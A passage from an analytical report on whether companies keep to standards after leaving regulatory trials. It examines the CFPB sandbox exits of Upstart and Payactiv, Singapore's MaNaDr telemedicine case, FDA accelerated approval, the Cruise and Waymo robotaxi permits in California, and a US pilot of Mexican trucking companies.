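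The firms' later actions give this reading little support. Upstart stayed under a monitor for almost two more years and tightened some of its tests, and Payactiv cut a fee. Both also gave up legal protection that would have been valuable to a company planning to break the rules. Under the letter, Upstart faced close monitoring but had the CFPB's assurance that it would not be penalised for discrimination in the model. In the deterrence model's terms, leaving lowered the chance of detection but raised the possible loss.

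Still, this evidence is weaker than it looks, because Upstart behaved well after June 2022 while Relman was still monitoring it, and nobody has published the approval ratio that would show whether the new variables widened the gap. The CFPB could also have ended the protection itself if it had found a serious problem, so the protection was worth less to a firm that expected to fail a review.

Slow review is the explanation with the most direct support, because both companies gave it and the CFPB largely agreed. American Banker's *CFPB terminates Payactiv's sandbox approval order* reports Payactiv's statement that leaving let it change its products without waiting for the agency. The trade news site PYMNTS, in *Payactiv news and trends*, described the programme in a headline as too slow for fast-moving start-ups. But the companies would have left at the same moment and given the same reason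 if they had feared what the review would find. It would help to know how much extra time the CFPB wanted from Upstart, because leaving to avoid a two-week wait would look much more suspicious than leaving to avoid a six-month one.

Market conditions probably mattered more for Upstart. It said it needed to keep its risk models accurate "during a period of significant economic change", and a model trained on past borrowers can become less accurate for new ones when the economy shifts. Relman made the same point about lending models in general. This explains why Upstart wanted to update the model soon, but it does not show that the update was safe to release without a review. New variables chosen in a hurry might need more checking than usual.

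The CFPB was also losing interest in these programmes. In May 2022 it called them ineffective and replaced the office that ran them, though it kept taking applications. Firms that already had protection could keep it until it expired, according to eMarketer's *Payactiv asks CFPB to terminate safe harbor protections*, so the new policy did not force either company out. But it made renewal less likely, which gave both companies less reason to put up with a delay.

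The order of events fits this fairly well for Upstart. The company announced its new variables in April, before the agency's retreat, so the retreat cannot explain why it wanted a new model. But it may help explain why Upstart did not wait, since the company asked to leave after the retreat, about a week before 8 June, and cited the agency's new priorities.

Payactiv probably gave up its protection when it did mainly because of the threat of removal. The CFPB was also under outside pressure. In October 2021, a coalition of 96 organisations and individuals sent it a letter criticising the order and urging it to regulate earned wage access as credit, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB terminates Payactiv sandbox approval order* (2022). The order had only six months left when Payactiv gave it up, and a company that expects to lose its protection can save some embarrassment by giving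 it up first. Payactiv may have sincerely wanted to cut fees, but it could have asked for a modification at any point in the previous 18 months.

On balance, both firms left to avoid a review of changes they wanted to make, and the public record does not show that either loosened its controls as a result. The two cases also show why it is hard to compare firms before and after exit, since a firm may leave just as its product changes. If Upstart's approval ratio had fallen in late 2022, the cause might have been the new variables, the loss of the CFPB's attention or the economy.

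Upstart could have separated at least the first of these. For the CFPB's tests, it had already run its applicants through a hypothetical traditional model to see whom that model would have approved. For a few months after leaving, it could have run new applicants through the retired version of its own model in the same way and given Relman the results from both versions.

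## Did health firms keep to trial standards once they had permission?

Singapore's health ministry closed its telemedicine trial in February 2021 because it judged that the trial had met its aims. In December 2024 it revoked the licence of a clinic run by one of the participants, MaNaDr, after finding that doctors there had held a very large number of video consultations lasting a minute or less. The case shows bad conduct after a trial, but there seem to be no public figures from the trial to show whether MaNaDr's conduct got worse. American drug regulation has much better figures, though they concern a narrower kind of promise.

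### Eleven firms and 40,000 consultations

The trial began on 18 April 2018 with two companies, WhiteCoat and RingMD. The Ministry of Health's *MOH Launches First Regulatory Sandbox to Support Development of Telemedicine* (2018) describes a plan to work with a few providers on suitable rules and then license telemedicine once the trial succeeded. MaNaDr, MyDoc, Doctor Anywhere and Speedoc joined on 7 September, according to Baker McKenzie's *More Medical Service Providers Join the Ministry of Health's Telemedicine Sandbox* (2018). Eleven providers eventually took part.

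Unlike most firms in a regulatory sandbox, these companies did not need temporary relief from the rules, because the existing law on clinics did not cover telemedicine. MaNaDr had launched its app in 2016. The trial therefore added supervision to a business that was already operating. In return, the companies got an early look at the future rules and a sandbox logo to display.

The ministry and the providers developed the safeguards together. Doctors were to use live video, which let them confirm the patient's identity and look for visible signs of illness. They were also to find out the patient's exact location at the start of the call, in case they needed to send an ambulance. In March 2020 the ministry turned these lessons into a free online course, which more than 6,200 people had completed by the time the trial closed.

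According to the Ministry of Health's *Voluntary Listing of Direct Telemedicine Service Providers* (2021), the 11 providers had carried out over 40,000 consultations in the trial "with no major patient safety issues or complaints reported".

If there were no major problems in 40,000 independent cases, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 1 in 13,000 on the rate of such problems. This bound covers all the providers together, and it holds only if someone would have noticed and reported every major problem. If MaNaDr handled an equal share, about 3,600 consultations, its own bound would be about 1 in 1,200. The ministry did not publish figures for each provider, or data on how long consultations lasted or how often they ended in a sick note.

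### More than two years without a licence

British firms normally come under the full rules as soon as they leave a sandbox. The companies in Singapore's trial left it 28 months before the new rules took effect, and during that time they had neither the trial's supervision nor a telemedicine licence. The ministry had expected to license telemedicine in 2022, but the part of the Healthcare Services Act that covers outpatient care, including remote consultations, took effect only on 26 June 2023.

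To cover the gap, the ministry set up a voluntary public list of providers. To join, a provider had to have its doctors take the online course, adopt measures such as identity checks and follow-up protocols, and declare that it complied. Close to 500 providers had joined by 22 February 2021. The legal news site Global Compliance News described telemedicine at the time as unregulated and advised companies to treat the list as a preview of the coming standards. Doctors still had to follow the ethical code of the Singapore Medical Council, which can discipline them.

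The list did give the ministry some leverage. From April 2021, only listed providers could offer certain state subsidies, or let patients pay from their medical savings accounts, for video follow-ups of chronic conditions. But this gave providers little reason to be careful with a patient who paid a few dollars for a sick note, because that business did not depend on the subsidies.

### What investigators found at MaNaDr Clinic

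The Ministry of Health received complaints about MaNaDr Clinic's teleconsultations in the months before August 2024, and on 16 August it ordered the clinic to stop them. In one sampled month, more than 100,000 consultations had involved a video call of one minute or less, and the shortest call lasted one second, according to the ministry's *MaNaDr Clinic Instructed to Stop Provision of Outpatient Medical Services via Teleconsultation* (2024). That month's short consultations alone were two and a half times the total that all 11 providers had carried out during the trial.

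In a sampled month, more than 1,500 patients received sick notes at least five times, and one patient received 19. Some case notes were almost empty, while others contained more detail than a doctor could plausibly have gathered in such a short call.

The clinic was still using video, as the trial's safeguards required, but a doctor cannot confirm a patient's identity, establish their location and assess their symptoms in a one-second call. The ministry's figure covers only the length of the video call, and some doctors may have learned more from text messages, since the clinic's basic price included five of them.

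The ministry announced in October that it intended to revoke the licence, and it referred 41 doctors to the Medical Council for inquiries into possible misconduct. Thirteen of them had worked for the clinic without approval from their public health care employers, and most of the 13 had held consultations while on duty in their public jobs. Seven lost those jobs, according to the Ministry of Health's *Regulatory Action Against MaNaDr Clinic and Doctors Involved In Potential Professional Misconduct* (2024).

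The revocation took effect on 20 December 2024 and covered in-person care as well. The Ministry of Health attributed the revocation to an "entrenched culture of disregard" for clinical and ethical standards and to a lack of effective internal controls (*Revocation of MaNaDr Clinic Pte Ltd's Licence to Provide Outpatient Medical Services*, 2024).

### The company's defence

MaNaDr's co-founder and chief executive, Siaw Tung Yeng, accepted the decision at a press conference in April 2025 but described the clinic as "independent". The clinic's parent company, Mobile-health Network Solutions, also owns the MaNaDr platform, which Siaw said served 50 to 100 other clinics. Mothership's *MaNaDr sets 1-minute requirement for teleconsultations before MC can be issued* (2025) reports that the company would now require consultations to last at least a minute before a doctor could issue a sick note. It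 would also record the audio of every consultation, vet clinics and doctors more strictly, and use AI to transcribe conversations and consolidate patient records.

The Ministry of Health rejected the first argument within a week. Its *Clarifications on Claims Made by MaNaDr* (2025) pointed out that Siaw had personally held the two posts responsible for the clinic's daily management and clinical governance. It added that lasting more than a minute does not make a consultation adequate, and that clinics remain responsible for the AI tools they use.

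The company's statements to investors also make the defence hard to accept. Mobile-health Network Solutions' *Form F-1 Registration Statement* (2024), filed six months before the ministry stopped the teleconsultations, presents the clinic as one of the group's main activities. It credits the group's "dedicated in-house medical team and standardized consultation protocols" with reliable, high-quality services. It also reports just over 120,000 teleconsultation requests across the platform in October 2023. Unless the platform had grown several times over by the month the ministry sampled, this one clinic must have handled a large share of its consultations.

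The one-minute rule is a weak control. A medical director at Fullerton Health, another provider, warned in The New Paper's *MaNaDr lapses a wake-up call to maintain ethical standards* that staff can meet a minimum duration by leaving the recording running. Checking a random sample of the new audio recordings would be more useful, provided someone outside the company chose the sample.

The distinction between clinic and platform does matter for regulation, however. The law firm Sidley explained in 2021 that the new Act would license providers of consultations but not "indirect" providers that only supply the technology. Four days after the revocation, the parent company said most of the clinic's teleconsultation patients were now using other clinics in its network. Teleconsultation revenue had recovered to about 55% of its peak, according to Mobile-health Network Solutions' *Form 6-K* (2024).

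The penalty was still severe. The group's revenue fell by 45.3% to $7.7 million in the year to June 2025, and Quartr's *Mobile-health Network Solutions (MNDR) H2 2025 earnings summary* (2025) attributes the drop to the group's exit from clinic operations. But the possible loss, as the deterrence model defines it, was smaller than the whole business, because the company could lose the clinic's licence and keep the platform.

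### Did the framework work?

Singapore's health minister, Ong Ye Kung, told Parliament in November 2024 that the country did not need to review its telemedicine standards. He argued that regulation cannot eradicate offences but ensures that regulators can correct bad practices promptly (Lee, 2024, *No need to review telemedicine regulations*). The ministry added in January 2025 that some misuse was to be expected in the early days of a new kind of service.

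The ministry acted quickly once it had the complaints, and it revoked the licence about four months after ordering the clinic to stop. It did so even though Siaw sat on several of the ministry's advisory committees, according to the company's filing, and both founders had received state medals for their pandemic work. This is evidence against the fear that regulators go easy on firms they have worked with.

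However, the ministry cannot correct a problem promptly if it detects it late. It could have found this one by requiring providers to report call lengths each month, since a computer can list every video call shorter than a minute. Instead, it learned of the problem from complaints, which are a poor way to detect unnecessary sick notes because a patient who wanted one has no reason to complain. The minister's argument also concerns enforcement under the new law, and does not show whether the trial was a reliable guide to how the companies would behave.

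### Did MaNaDr's conduct actually change?

The trial report counted major safety issues and complaints, while the investigators looked at call lengths, sick notes and case notes. Comparing the trial's clean record with the 100,000 short calls therefore does not show that MaNaDr relaxed its standards once the ministry stopped watching. None of the ministry's announcements about the clinic mentions an injured patient. By the trial's measure, MaNaDr might have looked as safe in early 2024 as it had in 2020, at least until the complaints arrived.

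MaNaDr may also have held very short calls during the trial. If it did, its conduct stayed the same, and the ministry either missed the problem or did not consider it serious. The ministry could find out from the call logs, if it or the company still has them. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a few dozen calls from each period would be more than enough to detect a rise from 5% to 50% in the share of calls lasting less than a minute.

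Even if the logs showed such a rise, it could have had causes other than the end of the trial. The pandemic began while the trial was running, and in 2020 MaNaDr won government contracts to provide remote care to migrant workers and to patients recovering at home. The parent company's revenue grew from $2.6 million in the year to June 2021 to $14.0 million in the year to June 2024. Telemedicine cases rose by 70% in the last of those years, according to a results announcement by Mobile-health Network Solutions (2024).

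Growth on this scale makes careful consultations expensive. Doctors at two other providers, quoted in The New Paper, said a thorough teleconsultation generally takes at least three to four minutes. Adding two minutes to each of 100,000 calls would take about 3,300 hours a month, or the full-time work of around 21 doctors. A company might keep calls short because it did not expect to be caught, or because it could not hire doctors fast enough. The timing would help to distinguish these explanations, since calls would be expected to shorten soon after February 2021 if deterrence had weakened, but gradually if growth was the cause. The ministry has not said which month it sampled.

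Pricing is another possible explanation. In late 2024 the clinic's consultations started at S$8.20 with one minute of video, and patients paid more for extra minutes. The founder of Pinnacle Family Clinic, a competitor that charges a fixed fee, said that patients who pay by the minute tend to cut consultations short. If MaNaDr introduced this pricing after the trial, the ministry's trial results were for a product that the company no longer sold by late 2024.

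### What became of the others

The other participants are a useful comparison because they left the same trial on the same day and went through the same pandemic. If ending supervision were enough to ruin a company's standards, several of them should have ended up like MaNaDr.

At least two were still operating in late 2024, and both had grown. Doctor Anywhere had over a million users in Singapore, and Speedoc had served about 180,000 patients. Both told reporters that they regularly audited the length and frequency of consultations and the issuing of sick notes. The companies made these statements while the whole industry was under suspicion, and the statements don't show how well the audits worked. Doctor Anywhere later suffered a data breach, according to CNA's *Doctor Anywhere hit by data breach, clinical records 'not affected'* (2026), but a breach five years after the trial is weak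 evidence of how its doctors treat patients.

By January 2025 the Ministry of Health had investigated or was investigating eight telemedicine providers. It had finished three cases, and its *Inappropriate Telemedicine Practices* (2025) lists the outcomes: MaNaDr lost its licence, another provider was briefly suspended and a third received a stern warning. The ministry did not name the other seven, so some may have been in the trial. Lee's *MOH investigates 8 telehealth providers for lapses* reports that the ministry received 59 complaints about 20 operators in 2024. Only 11 providers took part in the trial, so at least nine of those operators had never been in it.

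MaNaDr is therefore the only one of the 11 participants publicly known to have lost a licence. With so few companies, the true risk for a participant could easily be 2% or 30%. To judge whether graduates did better or worse than other providers, an outsider would need the names of the eight and the number of consultations each provider carried out.

### Drugs that go on sale before the final study

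The United States has a much larger programme for giving companies permission first and collecting part of the evidence later. Since 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, has been able to grant "accelerated approval" to drugs for serious conditions. A company normally has to show that its drug helps patients live longer or feel or function better. Under accelerated approval, it can start selling the drug after showing an early effect, such as shrinking tumours, that is reasonably likely to predict such a benefit. In return, it must usually carry out a confirmatory study. The FDA can withdraw the approval if the study fails or the company does not complete it with due diligence.

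This resembles exit from a supervised trial because the company gets access to the whole market while it still owes the regulator a confirmatory study. Before approval, delay postpones the company's first sales, but afterwards it can be profitable. Suppose a drug earns $20 million a month and there is a 40% chance that the confirmatory study will fail and end its sales. Finishing the study a year late then protects an expected $96 million in revenue (40% of $240 million). A company that is confident in its drug has a reason to finish sooner, since full approval removes the threat of withdrawal and may persuade doubtful doctors and insurers.

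A 2022 report by the inspector general of the US health department found that 104 of the 278 drug applications granted accelerated approval since 1992 still had incomplete confirmatory trials. For 35 of those 104, or 34%, at least one trial had passed its original completion date. Between 2018 and 2021, the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials.

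Many of the 104 applications were recent, so their trials were not yet due, and some of the trials that companies had already finished may also have been late. The 34% is therefore not a measure of how often companies miss their deadlines.

In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed 46 uses of cancer drugs for more than five years after the FDA granted them accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017.

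| Status after more than five years | Number of uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 29 | 63% |
| Withdrawn | 10 | 22% |
| Confirmatory study still running | 7 | 15% |

So most companies reached a result within that time, and more than a fifth of the uses came off the market. But only 20 of the 46 uses (43%) had been shown in a confirmatory study to improve patients' survival or quality of life. The FDA had converted some of the others to regular approval based on weaker measures, such as how long tumours took to start growing again. The promised studies therefore did not always provide the evidence that patients would most want.

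A study can run late even if the company is still trying to finish it. Patients have less reason to join a trial where they might get a placebo when a doctor can prescribe the drug. This probably slowed the study of Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, which the FDA approved in 2011. Only about a quarter of the women in the confirmatory trial were in the United States, and the results, which showed no benefit, came out in 2019. The FDA proposed withdrawing the drug in 2020, but the manufacturer contested this, and Makena stayed on the market until April 2023.

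### Moving the obligation before the approval

Congress changed the rules in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory study to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must report on the study's progress every six months instead of once a year, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug. Failing to pursue the study with due diligence is now itself a violation.

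Evidence from before the reform suggests that starting the confirmatory trial early helps. In *The On- and Off-Ramps of Oncology Accelerated Approval*, FDA staff led by Lola Fashoyin-Aje (2022) studied cancer drug approvals that were later withdrawn. The median time to withdrawal was 3.8 years when the confirmatory trial was already running at approval and 7.3 years when it was not. Companies that start early may be better organised in other ways, so the early start may not explain the whole difference. Still, a company that has already recruited patients and paid for trial sites has less work left to delay.

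The FDA has used the new powers. In March 2024 it declined to approve Regeneron's lymphoma drug odronextamab, and the company said the only obstacle was how far enrolment in the confirmatory trials had progressed. A month earlier, the FDA had used the faster procedure for the first time, to withdraw the myeloma drug Pepaxto. The withdrawal took about seven months from the formal proposal, compared with two and a half years for Makena. The Pepaxto case was easier in one respect, because the manufacturer had already stopped selling the drug in the United States.

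These cases show that the FDA is enforcing the rules more firmly, but not yet that companies finish their studies sooner. Withdrawals were already getting faster before the reform. Liu and colleagues found that the time from accelerated approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 years over their study period, and from 2021 the FDA's cancer division had been pressing companies over approvals whose confirmatory trials had failed. Drugs approved under the new law cannot be compared like for like with the 46 earlier uses until 2028, when the first of them reach five years from approval.

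The drug figures are also a limited guide to other trials. They measure whether a company produced the evidence it had promised, which is closer to disclosure than to how MaNaDr's doctors treated patients. They also have no matching rate from before approval, when drug trials often run late too. But the FDA recorded what each company had to produce and by when, so outsiders could count how many were late. Singapore's ministry could have done the same in February 2021 by giving each of the 11 providers a date for reporting its call lengths and sick notes.

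## What happened when transport trials led to wider permission?

California lets driverless-car companies move from testing to commercial service in steps. For eight years, the state's vehicle regulator required fewer reports from a company after the last step than before it. Two companies, Cruise and Waymo, won wider permission to carry paying passengers on the same day in August 2023. Cruise lost its driverless permits within 11 weeks, while Waymo was making more than a million passenger trips a month in the state two years later. Trials of Mexican trucks in the United States and electric scooters in Japan also led to wider permission, but neither produced good evidence on whether the firms' behavior changed.

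### California's steps to commercial service

A driverless taxi company in California needs permission from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the company's cars may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry passengers.

The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment (commercial use). CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* describes pilot programmes, in which passengers ride free, and deployment programmes, in which companies may charge fares. The testing permits and pilots are supervised regulatory trials, and moving to deployment is graduation from them.

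Few companies have received permission to deploy driverless vehicles in California. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that 36 companies may test with a driver, six have ever received a permit to test without one, and three have received a permit for driverless deployment. A company can keep its testing permits when it gets a deployment permit, so it can run supervised trials while also operating under the wider permission.

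Before April 2026, a company could apply for the next stage without completing a set amount of testing at the current one. It must now drive at least 50,000 test miles at each stage, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It must also submit a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that its hardware, software and operations are safe. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires 12 months of data on crashes and other safety events.

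The mileage minimum is too low to show much about injuries. By the 3/n rule, 50,000 miles without an injury crash are compatible with a true rate as high as 60 per million miles. Human drivers have very roughly three per million, so a company would need about a million miles without a single injury crash to show that its cars were at least as safe. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the safety case.

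### Reports that stop at graduation

When a company moved from a trial to wider permission, its reporting duties shrank under the DMV's 2018 rules but grew at the CPUC.

| Step | Earlier duties | Current duties |
|---|---|---|
| DMV testing with a safety driver | Crashes; yearly mileage and disengagements | Crashes, mileage, system failures and hard braking |
| DMV driverless testing | Crashes; yearly mileage and disengagements | The same as above, plus immobilisations |
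| DMV deployment | No crash or disengagement reports | Crashes, mileage, system failures and, for driverless cars, immobilisations |
| CPUC pilot | Quarterly totals for miles, waiting times, occupancy and wheelchair-accessible rides | The same as deployment once a company exceeds 300 trips a quarter |
| CPUC deployment | Quarterly data on each trip, with total counts of incidents and complaints | Data on each trip, each incident and each stoppage |

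A disengagement happens when the self-driving system fails, or when safety requires someone to switch it off. Suppose a company reports 100 disengagements a year, then moves 80% of its driving from testing to deployment. If its cars perform as before, it will report about 20, because it no longer has to report disengagements for most of its miles. An outsider could mistake the drop for better technology or for concealment.

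Companies with deployment permits kept sending crash reports to the DMV, according to the California State Assembly paper. But they had little to gain by stopping, because they also had to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator.

Stoppages were a more serious gap in the reporting rules. A driverless car that cannot continue may block a road until someone retrieves it or drives it remotely. San Francisco officials complained in January 2023 of stops that lasted from minutes to hours, and the DMV was learning of such incidents from social media and the news. Neither of the CPUC's programmes required details of stoppages until its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). Before then, a company whose cars regularly blocked streets could file every report on time and still leave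 almost no official record of the stoppages.

The 2024 decision also held larger pilots to the same standard as commercial services. Companies including Cruise and Waymo had argued that this would burden firms at an early stage. The CPUC exempted the smallest tests but wanted pilot data to help it judge later applications. Pilot and commercial operators must now both report a collision to the CPUC and NHTSA within one day, according to Highways News' *California strengthens driverless reporting detail requirements*.

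The DMV's new rules close most of its own gap, but they create two problems for anyone comparing a firm before and after graduation. Disengagement reports have ended for everyone, so that series cannot continue past the rule change. Hard braking is common enough to reveal a change within a modest number of miles, but companies must report it only while testing, so the required reports cover the year before graduation but not the period after it.

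Police can also issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, but the company must pass it to the DMV, normally within 72 hours. Police do not have to send a copy, so the DMV may not find out if a notice goes missing.

Federal reporting also changed when NHTSA's amended crash-reporting order took effect in June 2025. Makers of cars with driver-assistance systems, which still need a human driver, no longer have to report a crash just because a vehicle needed towing, according to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*. They must still report it if, for example, someone died or went to hospital, or an airbag inflated. Reported crashes of these cars could therefore fall after that date without any improvement in safety. In 2026 NHTSA asked to extend the reporting programme (*Incident Reporting for Automated Driving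 Systems*). If the federal duty ends, California will still require crash reports in the same format.

California may also turn some temporary exemptions into standing ones. In the CPUC's pilots, staff can exempt a company from certain rules for 12 months and renew the exemption once. The CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026) proposes letting several existing exemptions last as long as the company keeps its authorisation and the relevant facts stay the same. These cover matters such as who owns the vehicles, and the CPUC had observed no safety problems with them. Ending annual reviews of these exemptions seems reasonable, although staff would then depend more on companies to report changes.

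### What Cruise told officials about its crash

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, began driverless taxi service in San Francisco in the summer of 2022. On 10 August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to offer paid driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. The city had asked the commission to set safety requirements first and expand the service in stages, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision* (2023).

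Within days of receiving wider permission, Cruise cars blocked emergency responders, stalled at intersections and collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed to run at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night, as Smart Cities Dive reported.

On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian too and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to seven miles an hour. The pedestrian suffered severe injuries.

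Officials and Cruise disagreed about what Cruise had disclosed after the crash. The DMV said Cruise had at first shown it a video that left out the dragging, and that it learned of the dragging from NHTSA. In its suspension order, quoted by KQED, the DMV wrote that Cruise "failed to disclose that the AV executed a pullover maneuver". Cruise replied that soon after the crash it had "proactively shared information", including the full video, with the DMV, the CPUC and NHTSA.

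The CPUC separately alleged that Cruise told one of the commission's analysts on 3 October that the car had stopped immediately, and did not provide the video until 19 October (Liedtke, 2023, *GM’s Mary Barra set on ‘righting the ship’ at Cruise*).

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its response. The firm's report, published in January 2024, could reconcile much of the two accounts. Cruise staff had tried to play the full video in meetings with officials on 3 October, but poor internet connections probably stopped some officials from seeing all of it. The staff knew about the dragging but chose not to mention it, relying on the video to show it. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by then.

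The lawyers found no proof that Cruise's leaders or staff had meant to deceive officials in those meetings. They blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Cruise paid for the review, which is a reason for caution about the first finding, though the others were critical of the company. Even by the lawyers' account, a regulator with a bad connection was left with a false impression that nobody at Cruise corrected.

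The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October, and the CPUC suspended its permission to carry passengers. Three financial penalties followed in 2024:

- Cruise paid the CPUC $112,500 in a settlement, far below the $1.5 million that the commission could have sought for 15 days of alleged concealment.
- It agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for crash reports that left out the dragging.
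- It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted giving NHTSA a false report to influence an investigation, under a deal that let it avoid prosecution if it met the terms.

The criminal case was about a written report, so it weakens any defence based on bad internet connections. It also involved an admission of intent, which goes beyond the outside review's finding about the meetings.

The penalties total about $2.1 million. General Motors had lost nearly $6 billion on Cruise since the end of 2019, so the fines mattered far less than the loss of the permits. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a driver, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

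### Did wider permission change Cruise's conduct?

The dates alone do not show that Cruise became careless once it had the permission it wanted, because August 2023 was not its exit from a trial. Cruise had held a CPUC permit for driverless deployment since June 2022, and it still held a DMV permit for driverless testing when the crash happened. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds, two from the deployment rules and two from the testing rules. The August permission changed where and when Cruise could charge for driverless rides, but there is no sign that it changed how the cars responded to a collision.

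The increase in miles driven could explain why the fault appeared when it did. Until late 2022, driverless passenger services in California averaged under 10,000 miles a quarter. They covered over 672,000 miles between June and August 2023 and more than a million in the following three months, according to the CPUC. An event that happens once in a million miles would be expected about once in 25 years at the earlier pace and about once a quarter at the later one.

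Cruise's disclosure is harder to excuse, but the usual explanation of weaker supervision does not fit it either. In October 2023, Cruise was one of the most closely watched companies in the state, and the DMV had just cut its fleet in half. Being caught hiding something would have done it great harm, but officials learning the truth might have harmed it almost as much. A firm still waiting for its licence faces the same temptation to withhold information. The case is therefore a reason to be cautious about what firms report during trials as well as after them.

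The DMV's limited powers may have made matters worse. Under the 2018 rules, its only formal penalties were suspending or revoking a permit, so it had to negotiate the fleet cut. It had acted faster against a firm on trial, withdrawing Pony.ai's permit soon after one of the company's test cars hit a road divider and a sign in October 2021. Two cases cannot show that regulators are more lenient towards commercial services, but shutting down a business with paying customers is a bigger step than stopping a test. Since April 2026 the DMV has been able to restrict a company's fleet, area or hours without closing it down.

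### Waymo under the same permission

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, received its permission on the same day as Cruise, for the same city and from the same regulator. Waymo has kept its permission, so wider permission alone does not explain Cruise's trouble.

Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, including 32.3 million with passengers. In a study of 56.7 million driverless miles in several American cities up to January 2025, Waymo's researchers estimated that its cars had about 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had on similar roads. In later updates covering more than 100 million miles, Waymo reported similar reductions.

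Waymo employees did the analysis, but they used data on crashes that the company must by law report to NHTSA, so outsiders can check much of it. The analysis shows that Waymo's cars were much safer than human drivers after the company got wider permission, but not whether the cars had become more or less safe since the trial.

By the end of 2025, Waymo had also announced four software recalls. In a software recall, a company reports a safety defect to NHTSA and usually fixes it by updating the cars.

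| Recall announced | Vehicles | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Two cars hit the same pickup truck while it was under tow |
| June 2024 | 672 | A car hit a utility pole |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars passed stopped school buses |

The numbers rise because each recall covered most or all of a growing fleet, so they do not mean that the faults were getting worse. A recall is also partly a sign that risk controls are working, since the company has found a fault, reported it and changed the software. The school bus case is less reassuring, because the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded more violations after Waymo said it had fixed the problem.

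Waymo's weakest performance in San Francisco came during a power cut on 20 December 2025, when traffic signals went dark. Its cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly paper. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the company take its cars off the streets.

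A small trial could easily have missed this problem. A few staff can clear ten cars that stop in a blackout, but hundreds stopping together can overwhelm the streets and the company's phone line. Waymo may have had as many staff per car as in its trial and still had too few. The company has since updated its software to handle blackouts better.

Regulators have responded by setting standards for that control. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. According to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026), another law, SB 1246, allows local penalties of up to $10,000 when a driverless car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, and requires stronger support from operators starting in 2028.

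Waymo also still needs approval for some changes. In January 2026 it filed an updated passenger safety plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle, and the CPUC (2026) approved it on 14 August, 28 weeks later. Upstart gave up its no-action letter after waiting eight weeks for a review, but Waymo does not have that choice because it cannot legally carry passengers in California without the CPUC's permission.

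### Fifteen Mexican trucking companies

Under the North American Free Trade Agreement of 1994, the United States promised Mexican trucking companies access to its roads, but for years it confined most of them to zones near the border. Opponents, including the Teamsters union, argued that the trucks and drivers would be unsafe. From October 2011 to October 2014, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking, ran a trial that let approved Mexican companies make long-haul trips.

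Supervision loosened in stages during the trial. For at least the first three months, inspectors checked a company's trucks and drivers every time they entered the country. After that, they inspected the company about as often as other Mexican companies that crossed the border. After 18 months with a satisfactory record, a company could receive permanent authority. Electronic devices on the trucks recorded where they went.

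Under this design, comparing each company's violations in the first and second stages could have directly tested whether less inspection changes conduct. One complication, familiar from vehicle emissions tests, is that owners can prepare a vehicle for an inspection that is certain to happen.

Only 15 Mexican trucking companies took part in the trial. The FMCSA had estimated that it needed 46 to carry out 4,100 inspections, but it carried out more than 5,500 with those 15. The US transport department's inspector general still concluded in December 2014 that the 15 could not represent the Mexican companies likely to apply later. There were too few of them, and they had volunteered for a trial with unusually close monitoring, which a company with poor trucks would probably avoid.

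The large number of inspections does little to fix this. If the 5,500 inspections had been split equally, each company would have had about 367. With a correlation of 0.02 between results at the same company, they would provide about as much information as 660 independent inspections. A few companies did most of the driving, so the true figure would be lower.

The trial also involved less long-haul driving than its name suggests. The companies crossed the border about 28,000 times and drove roughly 1.5 million miles in the United States, or about 54 miles per crossing. Many trips must have stayed close to the border, where they could already operate.

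The FMCSA supplemented the trial data with records from 952 other companies that were Mexican-owned or based in Mexico and already had wider authority to operate in the United States. It found that Mexican companies were as safe as American and Canadian ones, and in January 2015 the government opened long-haul permits to Mexican applicants generally. Using the extra records was sensible, but it meant that the decision relied heavily on companies that had not been through the trial and had operated under different terms.

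Roadside inspections since then have not confirmed the opponents' fears. Inspectors have generally ordered Mexican companies' drivers off the road less often than American drivers, and have found serious defects in Mexican companies' trucks and American trucks at broadly similar rates. But most of these inspections involve short trips near the border, where trucks are checked far more often than elsewhere. The totals do not separate the 15 trial companies from the rest, or long-haul trips from short ones, so they cannot show whether companies kept up their trial standards afterwards.

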